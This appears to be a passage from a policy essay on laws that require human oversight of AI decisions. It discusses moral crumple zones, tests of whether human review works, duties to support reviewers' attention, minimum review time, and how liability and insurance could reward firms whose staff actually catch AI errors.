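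For example, a benefits agency might refuse to let software with a 10% error rate decide 10,000 claims by itself, but might accept the plan if a caseworker signs each decision. If the caseworker catches only a fifth of the errors, 800 people still get the wrong decision, compared with 1,000 without the caseworker.

The reviewer may also take the blame when a system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed despite having had little control over the failure, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, apply the term to users of AI agents. They cite OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control". They point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell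 what the agent has done or when to press it.

Both objections are good reasons to distrust a reviewer's signature, but they don't justify abolishing mandates. A mandate can place responsibility on the company. For example, Uber has to pay the Dutch fine, not the employees who reviewed the fraud signals. Without Article 22, the drivers could not have challenged the decisions on the ground that no person had really made them.

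Mandates also preserve the power to stop a system. That power is valuable even if routine review catches little, because stopping a system that is plainly doing damage takes less skill than noticing a subtle error.

Green's objection is strongest where a human reviewer is the main safeguard. It is weaker against the AI Act, which uses human oversight particularly for risks that remain after its other requirements are met. Many mandates also require more than the case for them supports. That case supports having an answerable company and someone with the authority and knowledge to intervene, which doesn't always require a person to approve every item.

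### Testing people and AI together

Green proposed requiring government agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. An experiment that counts the errors people and AI miss together measures how well review works, while a checklist shows only that a reviewer is present.

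Such an experiment would suit a company whose review effort has fallen for good reasons. The company could compare its old and new procedures, as the Swedish screening trial did, and keep the lighter one if it caused no more harm. The main drawback is cost, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would require such tests for every high-risk system. Because reviewers may become less alert after launch, Spatola wants agencies to test whether people can still detect failures after repeated use, and to keep monitoring for over-reliance.

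*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, similarly calls for rules that require a "demonstrated ability to override the system" and regular practice working without it. It also suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the whole job without AI, which is too strict as a general test. Mathematicians can check the formal statement of Fermat's theorem without being able to write Claude's proof of it. A company would also fail this test even if its staff had lost only skills they no longer needed.

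### Duties to support attention

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with what is known about why people review carelessly. Passi and Singh want developers to let users trace each part of an agent's output back to the steps that produced it, and to build in points where people can inspect or redirect the work. Employers would have to give overseers dedicated time, training and the authority to halt an agent.

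A company can meet these duties by providing good conditions for review, which make good results more likely but don't guarantee them. The duties would usually add little work for an efficient company. But a rule that fixed the number of points where an AI must stop for approval could force Anthropic to bring back permission prompts that people approve almost automatically. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the duty to current research, or by accepting lighter review when other safeguards are strong, as the British audit regulator does.

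### Minimum human effort

A law could instead set a minimum number of reviewers or minutes per decision, but reviewers could meet that requirement just by being present. At two minutes each, 10,000 decisions would take 333 hours, and a bored reviewer could wait for the time to pass without checking anything.

It would also penalise a company that had found a better way to work. A Swedish law requiring two radiologists for every mammogram would have ruled out the procedure that found more cancers with much less reading by radiologists.

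Minimums are easy to enforce, though, and they prevent approvals that take only seconds. They are most defensible where nobody can measure whether review works, or where a mistake could be very serious. They can also preserve skill if people spend the required hours working without AI.

### Liability and insurance

Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models how liability could reward firms for keeping people who can catch an AI's errors. A firm promises to pay its client an amount *D* if an AI error gets through and the client can prove it. Suppose the AI fails in a fraction *p* of jobs, clients can prove a fraction *a* of uncaught failures, and staff catch a fraction *s* of failures. The promise then costs the firm, on average per job:

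**paD(1 − s)**

If *p* = 2%, *a* = 50% and *D* = €100,000, a firm whose staff catch 80% of failures expects to pay €200 per job, while a firm whose staff catch 20% expects to pay €800. The skilled firm can therefore afford promises that the other can't, and those promises give clients better evidence of skill than a polished report that an AI could have written.

Insurance can weaken this signal. The table assumes that half the firms are skilled and that insurers charge only enough to cover expected claims.

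| | Skilled firm's cost per job | Unskilled firm's cost per job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €200 | €800 | €600 |
| 90% insured, same premium for everyone | €470 | €530 | €60 |
| 90% insured, premium based on an accurate audit | €200 | €800 | €600 |

An insurer that can't tell skilled firms from unskilled ones charges both the same, so skill saves a firm very little. Bauer proves more generally that extra insurance lets a promise distinguish skilled firms across a wider range of jobs only to the extent that the insurer audits the firms. The audit could cover training logs, staffing and drills in handling unusual cases.

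Liability rewards firms for review that works, because they pay for errors that get past review, however many hours their staff worked. A firm that reviews less because its AI has improved would pay less. But the insurer's audit could go back to rewarding firms just for having reviewers if it counts staff instead of testing them, since a firm that sensibly reduced its review team would look like one that had lost its skills.

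The signal also weakens as AI improves. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the €600 difference shrinks to €60. To restore the original difference, the firm would have to promise €1 million, and clients can't rely on a promise larger than the firm and its insurer can pay. Bastani and Cachon's bonuses for reviewers have a similar problem.

Bauer's model is theoretical, and real insurers differ on whether to cover AI. Some began to offer dedicated AI cover in 2025 and 2026, while some general liability policies started to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Even with good audits, liability gives firms little reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to them, and many of the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss cause harm of this kind.
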